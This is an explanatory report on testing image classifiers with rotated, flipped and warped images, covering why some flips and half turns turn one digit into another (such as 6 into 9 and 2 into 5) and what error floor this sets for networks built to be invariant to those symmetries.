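# Testing image classifiers on rotated, flipped and warped images, and why some flips turn one digit into another

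## Deformations, labels and what counts as an error

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of animals and objects. The class rarely depends on the object's exact position or tilt, so a good classifier should keep its answer when someone shifts the picture by a few pixels, turns it slightly or bends it a little. Robustness to deformation is the extent to which it does so. A deformation moves the content of an image to new positions without otherwise changing it. Noise, fog and changes of brightness are not deformations and are tested separately.

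A test of this robustness deforms labelled images and counts the classifier's mistakes. The count goes wrong when the deformation also changes the class. A 6 turned upside down is a 9, and a mirrored 2 can be a 5, so a classifier that changes its answer on such images may be reading them correctly.

### Images as grids, deformations as rules

A digital image is a grid of numbers. Much of this research uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with ten classes and 10,000 test images. Each MNIST image has 28 rows and 28 columns, and each number gives the amount of ink at one pixel, from 0 for none to 1 for full ink. For photographs, the usual collection is ImageNet. Its standard version has 1,000 classes, and experimenters commonly rescale and crop each photograph to a square of 224 or 299 pixels a side, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. To save computing time, some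 use ImageNet-100, a subset that keeps every tenth class. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of small colour pictures, 32 pixels a side.

One formula covers every deformation of such a grid:

x'(p) = x(p + v(p))

Here x is the old image, x' the new one, p a pixel position and v(p) an arrow starting at that position. To fill pixel p of the new image, the program follows the arrow to a place in the old image and copies the value there. The arrows for all the pixels together make up the displacement field. *ADef* (Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson, 2018) uses this rule and sets the old image to zero outside its frame, so a pixel whose arrow points beyond the edge is set to zero.

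The rule maps each pixel in the new image to a location in the old one, because moving each old pixel forward to its new place would leave some new pixels with no value. *Hierarchical Spatial Transformer Network* (2018) avoids these gaps by fetching each new pixel's value from the old image. Mapping backward also reverses signs, so to move a digit three pixels to the right, every arrow must point three pixels to the left.

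Arrows rarely end exactly on a pixel. The common remedy is bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the four pixels around the landing point. In the form that Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues (2015), in *Spatial Transformer Networks*, give, the weight of a neighbour is (1 − horizontal distance) × (1 − vertical distance), and pixels a full step or more away in either direction get no weight. Suppose the new pixel at column 12, row 5 has the arrow (−1.75, 0.5). It fetches from column 10.25, row 5.5. Let the four old values around that point be:

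| | column 10 | column 11 |
|---|---|---|
| row 5 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| row 6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

A quarter of the way along row 5 the value is 0.75 × 0.0 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, and along row 6 it is 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 1.0 = 0.55. The new pixel is halfway between the rows, so its value is the average of the two, 0.375.

### From two numbers to two numbers per pixel

The families of deformation differ in how much freedom they leave the arrows. A shift has the same arrow everywhere, so two numbers fix it. A rotation needs one number, the angle, and its arrows lengthen with distance from the centre. Scaling takes one number, or two if width and height change separately, and a shear, which slants the image as italics slant a letter, takes one. Combinations of all these are the affine maps, for which six numbers suffice. With positions (x, y) measured from the centre, the arrow of an affine map is

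((a − 1)x + by + c, dx + (e − 1)y + f),

and it vanishes everywhere when a = e = 1 and the other four numbers are 0.

Limits on deformations are hard to compare when they are stated in different units. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees together with shifts of up to 3 pixels on MNIST and 24 pixels on ImageNet. Rotating an image by θ moves a point at distance r from the centre by 2r·sin(θ/2). A 30-degree rotation therefore moves the midpoint of an MNIST image's edge about 7 pixels, more than twice the permitted shift, but does not move the centre.

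Elastic warps have the most freedom. Each pixel has its own arrow, described by two numbers, so a warp takes 1,568 numbers for an MNIST digit and 178,802 for a photograph 299 pixels square. Without further restriction, the formula would allow any scrambling of the pixels, including one that turns a 3 into an 8. A warp is elastic when neighbouring arrows are similar, usually because the program smooths the field. *Unlocking Robust Semantic Segmentation Performance via Label-only Elastic Deformations* (2025) describes the family as smooth, non-rigid transformations that change shapes while preserving continuity. Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, also requires the arrows to shrink to zero at the border, which keeps the frame in place while the inside bends.

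The size of a deformation has to be measured by its angle, its scale or the length of its displacement vectors, because the change in pixel values is a poor guide. Alaifari and colleagues deformed an MNIST digit in three separate ways, shifting it by two pixels along one axis and one along the other, rotating it by 10 degrees, and bending it with a smooth vector field. All three results look like minor variations on the original, but the largest change at any single pixel is large in each, because moving the edge of a pen stroke switches pixels between ink and blank.

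Flips have no continuous parameter. A horizontal flip swaps left and right, and a vertical flip swaps top and bottom. A tester who finds a 30-degree rotation too strong can try 10 degrees or 2, but flips have no milder versions. In the affine formula, a horizontal flip is the case a = −1. Lowering a from 1 stretches the image sideways until, at a = 0, every row holds only copies of its middle value. Below 0, the image reappears mirrored. Every continuous path from an unchanged image to a flip within the affine maps collapses the image at some point, because ae − bd starts at 1 and ends at −1, so it must pass through 0. A 180-degree rotation equals a horizontal flip followed by a vertical one, but it has ae − bd = 1 and can be reached gradually through smaller rotations. A tester can therefore limit rotations to a range in which a 6 is still a 6, but for flips can only choose whether to apply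 them and to which images.

### Invariance, equivariance and orbits

A classifier f is invariant to a transformation T if it gives the same answer before and after T is applied to the image, so that f(T(x)) = f(x). *Using and Abusing Equivariance* (Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert, 2023) gives the example of tissue examined under a microscope. A slice of tissue has no right way up, so a diagnosis that changed with the angle of the slide would be concerning.

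A network, or one of its layers, is equivariant if transforming the input transforms the output in a known, matching way: f(T(x)) = T'(f(x)). Invariance is the special case in which T' leaves the output unchanged. The standard example of equivariance is convolution, which slides one small filter over the whole image, so shifting the image shifts the output equally. T' can also differ from T. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) examined a filter that measures the change in brightness from left to right. The filter is equivariant to half turns: when the image makes a half turn, the output does too and also changes sign, because what used to brighten towards the right now darkens. After a quarter turn, no such rule connects the two outputs, because the filter now measures what used to be vertical change.

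Neither property can be assumed from a network's design. Edixhoven and colleagues built a small network meant to be invariant to quarter turns and trained it to tell an image from its rotated copy, which an invariant network cannot do. The network did this perfectly when the input was 32 pixels wide, but not at all when it was 33 pixels wide. The filter moved in steps of two pixels, and on the even-sized grid those steps landed on different pixels after the turn.

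The orbit of an image is the set of all images that a given set of symmetries can produce from it. Under the four quarter turns, the orbit of a handwritten 6 has four members: the upright 6, two that lie on their sides, and one that reads as a 9. A classifier invariant to quarter turns must give all four the same answer. Orbits divide the space of images into classes that don't overlap. *Geometrically Constrained and Token-Based Probabilistic Spatial Transformers* (2025) uses this fact to organise a robustness test over rotations and scalings. The division holds only if the set of symmetries contains every combination of its members and a way to undo each one. Rotations of up to 30 degrees fail this condition, because two turns of 20 degrees make 40.

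### When a changed answer is an error

The usual test deforms an image and compares the classifier's answer with the label stored for the original. If T is the deformation and y(x) is the class a competent human reader gives to image x, this comparison is sound only when y(T(x)) = y(x). Every robustness test depends on this condition. When it fails, correct answers can be scored as errors. For example, an upside-down 6 reads as a 9, but a classifier is marked wrong for answering 9 and right for answering 6. Answering 6 means the classifier has missed the change, a fault called excessive invariance.

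Even when a deformation preserves the true label, a changed answer is not the same as a wrong one. A classifier that labels a certain 6 as a 5 at every angle is invariant on that image but always wrong. If it labeled the upright 6 as a 5 but classified it correctly after a 5-degree rotation, the change would be an improvement. Reports on robustness therefore have to specify whether they count changed answers or wrong answers.

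Researchers know that a deformed image must keep its label, and they mostly check this by eye. Mu and Gilmer (2019), in *MNIST-C*, altered the MNIST test images in ways that included rotation, shift, scaling and shear. They call it critical that a human still perceives the same label, and report verifying this by thorough visual inspection. Modas set the strength of random warps in the same way, looking for the strongest distortion that left the content recognisable. Engstrom and colleagues kept the permitted range small and observed that a precise definition of visual similarity would have to capture human perception itself. A researcher's glance is probably enough for a 10-degree turn. It is weaker evidence when the aim is to deform images as far as the label allows, because the doubtful images then gather exactly at the chosen limit.

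Three terms describe what can happen to the label:

- A transformation of a given image is *label-preserving* if a competent reader still gives the original class.
- It is *label-changing* if the reader gives another class of the task.
- It is *label-destroying* if the result belongs to no class of the task, as with a mirrored 4.

When a deformation is label-changing, a classifier that still gives the original label is wrong. A label-destroying deformation leaves an image that fits none of the available classes, so counting correct answers is meaningless.

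Whether a transformation preserves, changes or destroys a label depends on the image, the amount of transformation and the task. A half turn preserves the label of a 0 or an 8, but not always that of a 6. A 6 rotated by 10 degrees is still a 6, but it stops being one somewhere on the way to 180 degrees, with no sharp border. If the task is to classify all ten digits, a half turn changes the 6's label to 9. If the task has only the digits 0 to 8, the half turn destroys the label because no class fits the image. If the task is to tell digits from letters, the half turn preserves the label.

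Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, draw a similar three-way distinction for networks with built-in symmetry, and also define it for each pair of image and transformation. Their examples are 0 for correct, 6 for incorrect and 4 for extrinsic. Their third category differs because a case is extrinsic when the transformed image has zero probability of occurring in the data, regardless of how a reader would label it. An upside-down photograph of a cat may never occur in a given collection, which would make it extrinsic, but any reader would still label it "cat", so the half turn preserves its label. Treating the two schemes as equivalent would remove many images that have a right answer from a test.

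### Blank corners, lost content and blur

Software that deforms an image can also change it in ways unrelated to the deformation, and these changes may cause a classifier's errors. Rotating a square image leaves the corners of the frame without pixel values, and most programs fill them with black. This is harmless on MNIST, where the background is also black, but it gives a photograph four black triangles that the training images never had. Edixhoven and colleagues found that these corners lower accuracy by themselves. They blacked out everything beyond the largest circle that fits in the frame, in both training and testing, so that every image has the same black surround at every angle. This removes about a fifth of the picture's area.

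The kind of filling used in the gaps matters less than whether the classifier was trained on it. Engstrom and colleagues also tried filling the gaps with a mirror image of the picture's edge. Networks trained with one kind of filling and tested with the other lost significant accuracy, while a network trained on a random mixture of the two did roughly as well as the better of the networks trained on only one.

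Rotating and shifting an image also pushes some of its content out of the frame, where no classifier can recognise it. To check whether this explained the errors, Engstrom and colleagues added a black margin around each image before deforming it, so that nothing was lost, and trained new networks on the padded images. On CIFAR-10, random rotations and shifts lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by 32 percentage points without the margin and by 22 with it. On ImageNet, the drop grew from 13 points to 27 with the margin. Lost content may therefore account for part of the drop on CIFAR-10's small images, but it cannot be the main explanation. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) also reports similar results with and without such a margin.

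Interpolation blurs an image. For example, shifting a one-pixel-wide line by half a pixel makes it two pixels wide at half strength. *Tangent incompleteness under coupled image transformations* (Bounja and Sakat, 2026) gives the effect of moving an image t pixels (less than one) along a row. Each pixel's value changes by t times the local slope, plus half of |t| times the local curvature, which is the sum of the two neighbours minus twice the pixel itself. The slope term is the movement and changes sign with its direction, while the curvature term is the blur and is the same in both directions. Because of such effects, successive deformations do not add up exactly. Two 45-degree turns, for instance, give a blurrier image than one 90-degree turn.

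Flips, half turns, quarter turns and shifts by whole pixels need no interpolation, since they only rearrange existing pixel values. *REViT* (2026) illustrates the difference with a 90-degree turn, which preserves every value, and a 45-degree turn, which mixes them. This difference can show up in test results. The network in *Harmformer* (2024) is designed to treat all angles alike, but its accuracy on rotated MNIST digits still peaks at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, where no interpolation is needed.

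It is harder to say how much damage blur does, partly because some measures are insensitive to it. Schlesinger and colleagues compared MNIST images with their own rotated copies, without using a network, on a similarity score that runs from 0 to 1. The score was exactly 1 at quarter turns and about 0.0001 lower at other angles. Such a small drop could still matter, because the same score stayed above 0.999 in a further experiment where interpolation had introduced a 13 percent error into a network's internal features. A more direct control is to turn each image by 20 degrees and then back again. The result is upright but has been interpolated twice, so if accuracy on these images matches accuracy on the originals, blur is unlikely to explain errors on the images turned only once.

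## Which flips and rotations turn one digit into another

Whether a flip or a half turn changes a digit depends on the digit's shape, and shapes vary with the font and the writer. Seven-segment displays, used in calculators and alarm clocks, avoid that variation because every digit is made from the same seven bars. A flip only swaps bars, so the result is easy to check by hand.

### The ten digits on a seven-segment display

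Engineers letter the bars clockwise from the top: a is the top bar, b the upper right, c the lower right, d the bottom, e the lower left and f the upper left. The middle bar is g. Each transformation is then a set of exchanges:

- A horizontal flip exchanges b with f and c with e.
- A vertical flip exchanges a with d, b with c, and f with e.
- A half turn exchanges a with d, b with e, and c with f.

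Take the 2, which lights a, b, d, e and g. A horizontal flip moves b to f and e to c, so the lit bars become a, c, d, f and g, and these are exactly the bars of a 5. A half turn exchanges a with d and b with e, but all four are already lit, and the remaining pair, c and f, are both dark. The 2 therefore stays a 2. The same procedure gives the other digits:

| Digit | Lit bars | Horizontal flip | Vertical flip | Half turn |
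|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a b c d e f | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | b c | 1 (shifted) | 1 | 1 (shifted) |
| 2 | a b d e g | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | a b c d g | no digit | 3 | no digit |
| 4 | b c f g | no digit | no digit | no digit |
| 5 | a c d f g | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 6 | a c d e f g | no digit | no digit | 9 |
| 7 | a b c | no digit | no digit | no digit |
| 8 | a b c d e f g | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | a b c d f g | no digit | no digit | 6 |

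Of the 30 cases, 12 keep the label, 6 change it and 12 give no digit. These counts treat a 1 on the left side of its cell as a 1. If the bars had to match exactly, two of the cases that keep the label would instead give no digit.

The horizontal flip, vertical flip and half turn each change the label of exactly two digits, but the horizontal flip preserves three digits, the vertical flip four and the half turn five. The half turn preserves 1, 2 and 5, as well as the 0 and 8 that Wang and colleagues give as examples. If a tester applies a half turn to a test set with equal numbers of all ten digits and keeps the stored labels, only half of those labels are still right. After a horizontal flip, only 30 percent are.

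Some entries follow from others, because a half turn equals a horizontal flip followed by a vertical one. If a half turn leaves a digit unchanged, both flips must produce the same figure, which is why 2 becomes 5 under either flip. A vertical flip leaves 3 unchanged, so a horizontal flip and a half turn both turn it into a capital E.

Whether a flipped or rotated digit counts as "no digit" depends on the list of classes. On a display that shows hexadecimal digits, which run from 0 to 9 and then from A to F, a horizontal flip changes the label of a 3 to E. After a half turn, a 4 looks like an h and a 7 looks like an L, which is how schoolchildren spell words on upside-down calculators. Displays also differ in how they draw 6 and 9. Some leave out both the top bar of the 6 and the bottom bar of the 9, and a half turn still exchanges the two digits. If a display leaves out only one of these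 bars, a half turn of either digit differs from the other digit by one bar.

### Why a mirrored 6 is not a 9

Turning a 6 into a 9 takes both a horizontal and a vertical flip. On a seven-segment display, a 6 has every bar lit except b, and a 9 has every bar lit except e. A horizontal flip alone moves the dark bar of the 6 from b to f, which gives a backwards 6. A vertical flip alone moves it from b to c, which gives a backwards 9. Applying both flips moves it from b to e, which gives a 9.

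An upright card with a 6 on it appears as a reversed 6 in a wall mirror and as a reversed 9 in a puddle. Rotating the card 180 degrees gives a normal 9. People call both the puddle reflection and the rotated card "upside down", which may be the source of the mistake.

Technical names can mislead in the same way, because some authors name a flip after its mirror line and others after the direction the content moves. *Priming effects in reading words with vertically and horizontally mirrored letters*, for example, uses "vertical mirror-image" for an image with left and right exchanged, which is a horizontal flip in this report's terms. Applying the software's flip to one 6 before running a test shows which kind of flip it performs.

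### Handedness

The pairs 2/5 and 6/9 differ in handedness, or chirality. *Visual Chirality* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2020) calls an object chiral if it can't be rotated and shifted to match its own reflection. A left hand is chiral because its reflection is a right hand. For flat figures such as digits, the rotations and shifts must stay within the plane.

The 2 and the 5 on the display are mirror images. If the digits were cut out of card and laid on a table, sliding or rotating the 2 would never make it cover the 5, but flipping it over would. The 6 covers the 9 after a half turn, without being flipped, so they are the same shape in two orientations.

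The quantity ae − bd from the affine formula gives a short proof that no single flip can turn a 6 into a 9. It is 1 for every rotation and −1 for every flip, and applying one transformation after another multiplies their values. Any combination with an odd number of flips therefore has value −1 and reverses handedness. The 6 is chiral, and the 9 is a rotated 6 with the same handedness, so turning one into the other takes an even number of flips, while turning a 2 into a 5 takes an odd number.

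Limiting the angle of rotation in a test keeps 6 and 9 apart. No rotation turns 2 into 5, but a flip can, so a test can keep them apart only by leaving out flips. The digits 4 and 7 are chiral too, but their mirror images are not digits. The digits 0, 1, 3 and 8 are achiral because each has a mirror line.

### The eight symmetries of a square image

A display cell is taller than it is wide, so a quarter turn does not fit it back onto itself. Most test collections use square images, and a square has eight symmetries: leaving it alone, turning it by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and flipping it horizontally, vertically or across either diagonal. A diagonal flip equals a quarter turn followed by a horizontal or vertical flip. Weiler and Cesa (2019) note in *General E(2)* that these are the only rotations and flips about a point that are exact symmetries of a pixel grid.

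Diagonal flips add a new pair, 4 and 7. Weiler and Cesa observe that a reflection and a quarter turn approximately relate the two digits when handwritten. The match is easiest to see with a 4 that is open at the top and a 7 that has a short bar through its stem, as many Europeans write it. The open 4 starts with a short stroke down, turns a corner into a horizontal bar, and has a long stem crossing that bar. Flipping it across the diagonal from top left to bottom right turns every row into a column. The short stroke becomes the top of the 7, the horizontal bar becomes its stem, and the old stem becomes the bar through it. A program that mistakes rows for columns when loading images performs the same flip.

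The same passage lists 2 and 5 as a pair related by a half turn. This is wrong on the display, where a half turn leaves 2 unchanged and a flip turns it into 5. Because even a careful source can make this mistake, it is safer to work out such pairs from the bars or by drawing them.

The number of different images in an orbit is eight divided by the number of symmetries that leave the figure unchanged. Only the symmetry that does nothing leaves a 6 unchanged, so its orbit has eight members. Two of them are the digits 6 and 9, and the other six lie on their sides, face the wrong way, or both. Two symmetries leave a display-style 2 unchanged, the one that does nothing and the half turn, so its orbit has four members: the 2, the 5 and two figures on their sides.

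### Print and handwriting

Curves and slants break some of these matches in printed digits. A printed 2 has a curved top and a flat base, while a printed 5 has a flat top and a curved bottom. A vertical flip moves the flat stroke of the 2 to the top and its curve to the bottom, which makes a passable but rather angular 5. A horizontal flip leaves the curve at the top, where a 5 should be flat, so the result looks more like a reversed 2. The two flips give the same figure on the display only because its 2 looks the same after a half turn, which is not quite true of a printed 2.

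The match between 6 and 9 is more reliable. Many typefaces draw the 9 as a rotated 6, and makers of billiard balls underline both numbers because a ball has no right way up. In other typefaces the 9 has a straighter tail or a bowl of a different size. Handwriting varies more, and many people write the 6 with a curved back and the 9 with a straight stem. After a half turn, their 9 looks like a stiff 6, though most readers would probably still accept it as a 6.

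Handwriting that leans to the right still leans to the right after a half turn, because a half turn maps every line onto a parallel one, but a horizontal or vertical flip makes it lean to the left. A flipped handwritten 8 is still an 8, but few training images lean that way, and a classifier may get it wrong because of the slant alone. Individual handwriting habits also create pairs that the display does not have. A 2 with a loop at its foot can pass for a 6 after a half turn.

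For handwritten digits, the display table lists pairs to watch for, but human readers have to decide which label a particular image has after a flip.

### Why a mirrored cat is still a cat

A cat's body is nearly symmetric about a plane that runs from nose to tail. Lin and colleagues point out that reflecting an achiral object, one that matches its own mirror image, is equivalent to changing the viewpoint. A mirrored photograph of a cat facing left is therefore close to what a camera on the cat's other side would have recorded. A digit has no other side to photograph, and the convention that links its shape to a number also fixes which way the shape faces. The sign for five could have faced either way, but because writers use its mirror image for two, the direction now distinguishes the two digits.

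Research on reading suggests that people have to learn to tell a letter from its mirror image. According to Nakamura, Makuuchi and Nakajima (2014), in *Mirror-image discrimination in the literate brain*, the human visual system automatically forms a common representation of an object and its mirror image, and learning to read seems to partly suppress this for letters. Fernandes, Pascual and Araújo (2025), in *Mirror invariance dies hard during letter processing by dyslexic college students*, review experiments in which children saw a string of letters for a few hundredths of a second and then a word to recognise. For children in the second to fourth grades, "aldum", with a mirrored b, sped up recognition of ALBUM as much as "album" did, while "alqum", with a rotated b, did not. By the fifth grade, the children responded differently to a mirrored b, d or p than to the real letter, and by the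 end of the sixth grade they also did so for r, t and f, whose mirror images are not letters.

Children's writing shows the same gap between seeing a direction and remembering it. Fischer and Luxembourger (2018), in *Mirror-Image Equivalence and Interhemispheric Mirror-Image Reversal*, report that children aged five and six reversed about 0.4 percent of digits and capital letters when copying them but more than 21 percent when writing them from memory. A group of 1,563 children reversed 49.3 percent of the 3s they wrote but only 11.8 percent of the 4s. The researchers attribute this difference to children turning characters that seem to face left, such as 3, towards the direction of writing.

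Some figures marked "no digit" in the table are reversed digits, incorrectly written but still recognizable. A teacher who finds a backward 3 in an exercise book knows which digit the child meant, and a reader forced to choose one of the ten classes would probably choose 3.

### Letters, road signs and medical images

In plain typefaces, the letters b, d, p and q are the same shape in four orientations. A horizontal flip exchanges b with d and p with q, a vertical flip exchanges b with p and d with q, and a half turn exchanges b with q and d with p. Each of these changes the label to another letter, whereas flipping a 6 does not produce another digit. If the task includes both letters and digits, a flipped 6 can also match another label. A display 6 without its top bar has the same shape as a b, and its horizontal flip is a d.

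In *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used characters like these to test reading a turned image separately from predicting how it would read. They built 342 strings of one to five characters, using only characters that have a rotated reading, and tested nine open vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Six of the models read the strings correctly at least 93 percent of the time in both orientations. When asked what a string would read after a half turn, without being shown the turned image, no model was right more than 6.14 percent of the time. When using such a model to label turned characters, it is therefore better to give it the turned image than to ask it to predict the reading.

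Flipping a road sign can reverse its instruction. *Traffic Sign Recognition Dataset and Data Augmentation* (2023) warns against flipping or rotating left-turn and right-turn signs when enlarging a training set. *CeyMo* (2021), a collection of road markings, had fewer left arrows than right arrows, so it flips images with arrows and uses the results as examples of the mirrored class. It leaves out images with bus-lane, cycle-lane and "slow" markings because those markings lose their meaning when flipped.

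Training on flipped images can make a classifier less accurate even when no flipped sign looks like a sign of another class. In *CURE-TSR* (2017), adding flipped signs to the training set lowered average recognition accuracy by more than 6.5 percent. One cause was the no-parking sign, which has a single diagonal line. Flipping the sign reverses the diagonal's slope, and a simple classifier trained on both versions formed a pattern with two crossing diagonals, as on the no-stopping sign.

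Flipping a medical image can preserve one of its labels and change another. A flipped X-ray of a broken left knee still shows a broken knee, but it looks like a right one. The side is so hard to tell from the anatomy that radiographers place a marker in the image. *Determining the anatomical site in knee radiographs using deep learning* cites the case of a premature baby who died after doctors, working from an X-ray without a marker, operated on the wrong side of the chest.

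Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable polar-flow decomposition for torsional nystagmus lateralization in posterior-canal BPPV*, classified videos of eye movements to determine which ear was affected by a form of vertigo. A horizontal flip turns the pattern for one ear into the pattern for the other and leaves a normal recording normal, so they added a flipped copy of every sample and swapped the left and right labels on the copies.

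Flips also get into medical data by accident. Glen, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Beware (Surprisingly Common) Left-Right Flips in Your MRI Data*, found brain scans with left and right exchanged in all three large public collections they examined. Wrong or missing orientation data in the files caused the errors, which went unnoticed because a brain looks much the same when mirrored. To detect a flip, they align two scans of the same person, first as stored and then with one scan flipped, and compare how well they fit. This check was right for all 178 people in a trial with deliberate flips. With macaques, whose brains are more symmetric, it was right for 17 of the 19 animals whose scans could be aligned. It cannot detect a flip that affects both scans.

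### How photographs reveal a flip

A horizontal flip may be detectable even when it preserves every class label. Lin and colleagues trained networks to decide whether a photograph had been flipped, a task on which guessing is right 50 percent of the time. They used 700,000 Instagram photographs of people and set aside 5,000 for testing. They also tested the networks, without further training, on more varied photographs from Flickr.

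| Preparation of the photographs | Accuracy on Instagram | Accuracy on Flickr |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photographs, resized | 92% | 57% |
| Random crops | 80% | 59% |
| Random crops, trained without photographs containing text | 74% | 55% |

The 92 percent figure overstates how much can be learned from the scenes themselves. Maps of the image regions that influenced the network's decision often highlighted the corners, where JPEG compression leaves uneven traces. JPEG divides a picture into small blocks starting from the top left, so any incomplete blocks lie along the right and bottom edges, and a horizontal flip moves those on the right to the left. Random cropping removed the most obvious traces, but not necessarily all of them. In experiments on random noise, the combination of JPEG compression and the colour reconstruction that cameras perform left a detectable difference between original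 and flipped images even after cropping.

The remaining cues came largely from human habits. Writing was the strongest cue. Without it, the network relied on cues such as shirt collars, which usually button on a consistent side, watches, which people mostly wear on the left wrist, and phones held up to a mirror. Faces also gave some information. A network trained on a collection of portraits reached 81 percent accuracy on that collection and 60 percent on another. In the portraits, Lin and colleagues found about twice as many people with their hair parted from left to right as from right to left, and more than two thirds looking towards the left. The drop in accuracy suggests that part of the 81 percent came from how the first collection was put together.

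Lin and colleagues call this property of an image collection visual chirality. It is the degree to which images and their mirror images differ in how often they occur. A hand is chiral as an object, but left and right hands appear about equally often, so pictures of hands have little visual chirality. Conversely, pictures of a symmetric object have visual chirality if photographers always shoot it from the same side.

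*Asymmetry between right and left optical coherence tomography images* gives a medical example, a network that told scans of right and left retinas apart with an AUC of 0.999, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. After the experimenters mirrored the left-eye scans, which should have made them look like right-eye scans, the AUC was still 0.902.

The Flickr results suggest that a flip usually leaves only slight traces in everyday pictures, although networks trained on Flickr itself might have found more. A flip reverses any writing in a photograph, so a classifier that recognises a bottle by its label or a shop by its sign loses that clue.

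## What a classifier loses by ignoring a symmetry that changes labels

Engineers can design a network to be invariant to flips and turns, whatever examples they train it on. Such a network usually needs fewer examples, because what it learns from one orientation applies to the others. On digits, however, this invariance forces mistakes wherever a half-turned 6 matches a 9. Using the 2023 theory of Wang and colleagues, a designer can calculate, before training, the smallest error such a network can have.

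### How a built-in symmetry relates to the data

Let p(x) be the probability that image x turns up, which the theory assumes to be the same in training and testing, and let gx be the image after a transformation g to which the classifier is invariant. In the three-way scheme of Wang and colleagues, the symmetry is *correct* if gx also occurs in the data with the same label, *incorrect* if it occurs with a different label, and *extrinsic* if it never occurs. Combined with a reader's verdict, the scheme gives these cases:

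| A reader's verdict on gx | gx occurs in the data | gx never occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Same class (label-preserving) | correct: a half-turned 0 | extrinsic: an upside-down cat |
| Another class (label-changing) | incorrect: a half-turned 6 that matches a real 9 | extrinsic: a half-turned 6 that matches no real 9 |
| No class (label-destroying) | none | extrinsic: a half-turned 4 |

The middle column of the bottom row is empty because every image in the data has a label. The half-turned 6 appears in both columns. People read it as a 9 either way, so their answers can't show whether the symmetry is incorrect or extrinsic. It is incorrect if the data contain a 9 that matches the turned 6 pixel for pixel, and extrinsic otherwise.

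### One answer per orbit

The error of a classifier h is the total probability of the images it gets wrong. If h is invariant, a lower bound on this error follows in four steps:

1. Sort the images into orbits. Orbits do not overlap, so the total error is the sum of the errors within them.
2. Within one orbit O, the classifier gives a single answer c. It is right on the images whose label is c and wrong on all the others, so its error there is P(O) − P(O, c). Here P(O) is the probability of the whole orbit and P(O, c) the probability of the part labelled c.
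3. This error is smallest when c is the label with the largest share of the orbit, the majority label. The error in O is therefore at least k(O) = P(O) − max P(O, c), where the maximum runs over all labels. Wang and colleagues call k(O) the total dissent.
4. Adding up the orbits gives error(h) ≥ Σ k(O).

For continuous data, integrals replace the sums. If an orbit contains three or more labels, the majority label may cover less than half of it. A classifier that gives every orbit its majority label reaches the bound, so no stronger bound is possible.

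Wang and colleagues illustrate the bound with four points and two labels. One symmetry swaps x₀ with x₁ and x₂ with x₃. The points x₀ and x₁ have different labels and probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4, while x₂ and x₃ have the same label and a combined probability of 0.3. An invariant classifier must give x₀ and x₁ the same label, so the best one uses the label of x₁, the more probable point, and is wrong on x₀. It can label x₂ and x₃ correctly, so the bound is 0.3, the probability of x₀.

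Wang, Park and colleagues (2022) proved an earlier version in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry*, which assumes that all the images in an orbit are equally likely. For the four points, that version would give half of 0.7, or 0.35, which is too high because a classifier can achieve 0.3.

The bound holds for networks of any size and any amount of training data. When the labels are invariant and the data symmetric, an invariant network may still be less expressive than an ordinary one, but a larger network can make up for the loss. According to *Drawback of Enforcing Equivariance and its Compensation* (2025), enlarging the invariant network by a factor equal to the number of symmetries can do this relative to a two-layer network.

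Suppose that all ten digits are equally common, that every 9 is an exact half-turned copy of a 6, and that no other digits match. The 6s and 9s make up 20 percent of the images, and an invariant classifier gets at least half of them wrong, so its error is at least 10 percent. It can divide these errors between the two digits in any way, for instance by labeling every 6 and 9 as a 9, but its accuracies on 6 and 9 cannot add up to more than 100 percent. If 12 percent of the images were 6s and 8 percent were 9s, the minimum error would be 8 percent.

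The bound also depends on the typeface. On a seven-segment display, flips exchange 2 and 5 exactly, so a network invariant to both flips and half turns would confuse 2 with 5 and 6 with 9, and its error would be at least 20 percent. A network invariant only to horizontal flips would confuse only 2 with 5, so its error would be at least 10 percent.

A network can also have symmetries that its designer never intended, and these count towards the bound too. Hume, Bamberger and Bronstein (2026), in *Symmetry Slippage in Equivariant ML*, call this symmetry slippage. In their simplest example, a network receives only the lengths and dot product of two arrows in the plane. This makes it invariant to rotations, as intended, but also to reflections, which change the sign of the quantity it had to learn. With one arrow fixed, the trained network gave the right answer when the other arrow pointed to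 one side of it and the wrong sign when it pointed to the other. Adding the signed area spanned by the arrows as a fourth input removes the unwanted symmetry. A digit classifier with the same fault would confuse a display 2 with a 5 even if its designer wanted only rotation invariance.

### The experiment on printed and handwritten digits

Wang and colleagues compared an ordinary convolutional network with one invariant to all eight symmetries of the square (the group D4). Both had five layers and about the same number of adjustable parameters. Each run used 5,000 training images, 1,000 images for deciding when to stop training and 1,000 test images. The test images were ordinary upright digits, so any drop in the invariant network's accuracy occurs even when no image is rotated or flipped.

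| Accuracy (%) | Printed, ordinary | Printed, invariant | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All digits | 96.62 | 92.50 | 98.21 | 96.15 |
| 2 | 97.06 | 96.94 | 98.62 | 91.84 |
| 5 | 92.90 | 93.52 | 98.47 | 95.04 |
| 4 | 98.04 | 97.91 | 98.08 | 95.49 |
| 7 | 97.85 | 98.42 | 97.04 | 95.67 |
| 6 | 94.93 | 63.08 | 97.99 | 93.71 |
| 9 | 96.13 | 76.17 | 96.81 | 95.34 |

On the remaining digits (0, 1, 3 and 8), the two networks differed by less than one percentage point, except on printed 8s, where the invariant network was 2.2 points better.

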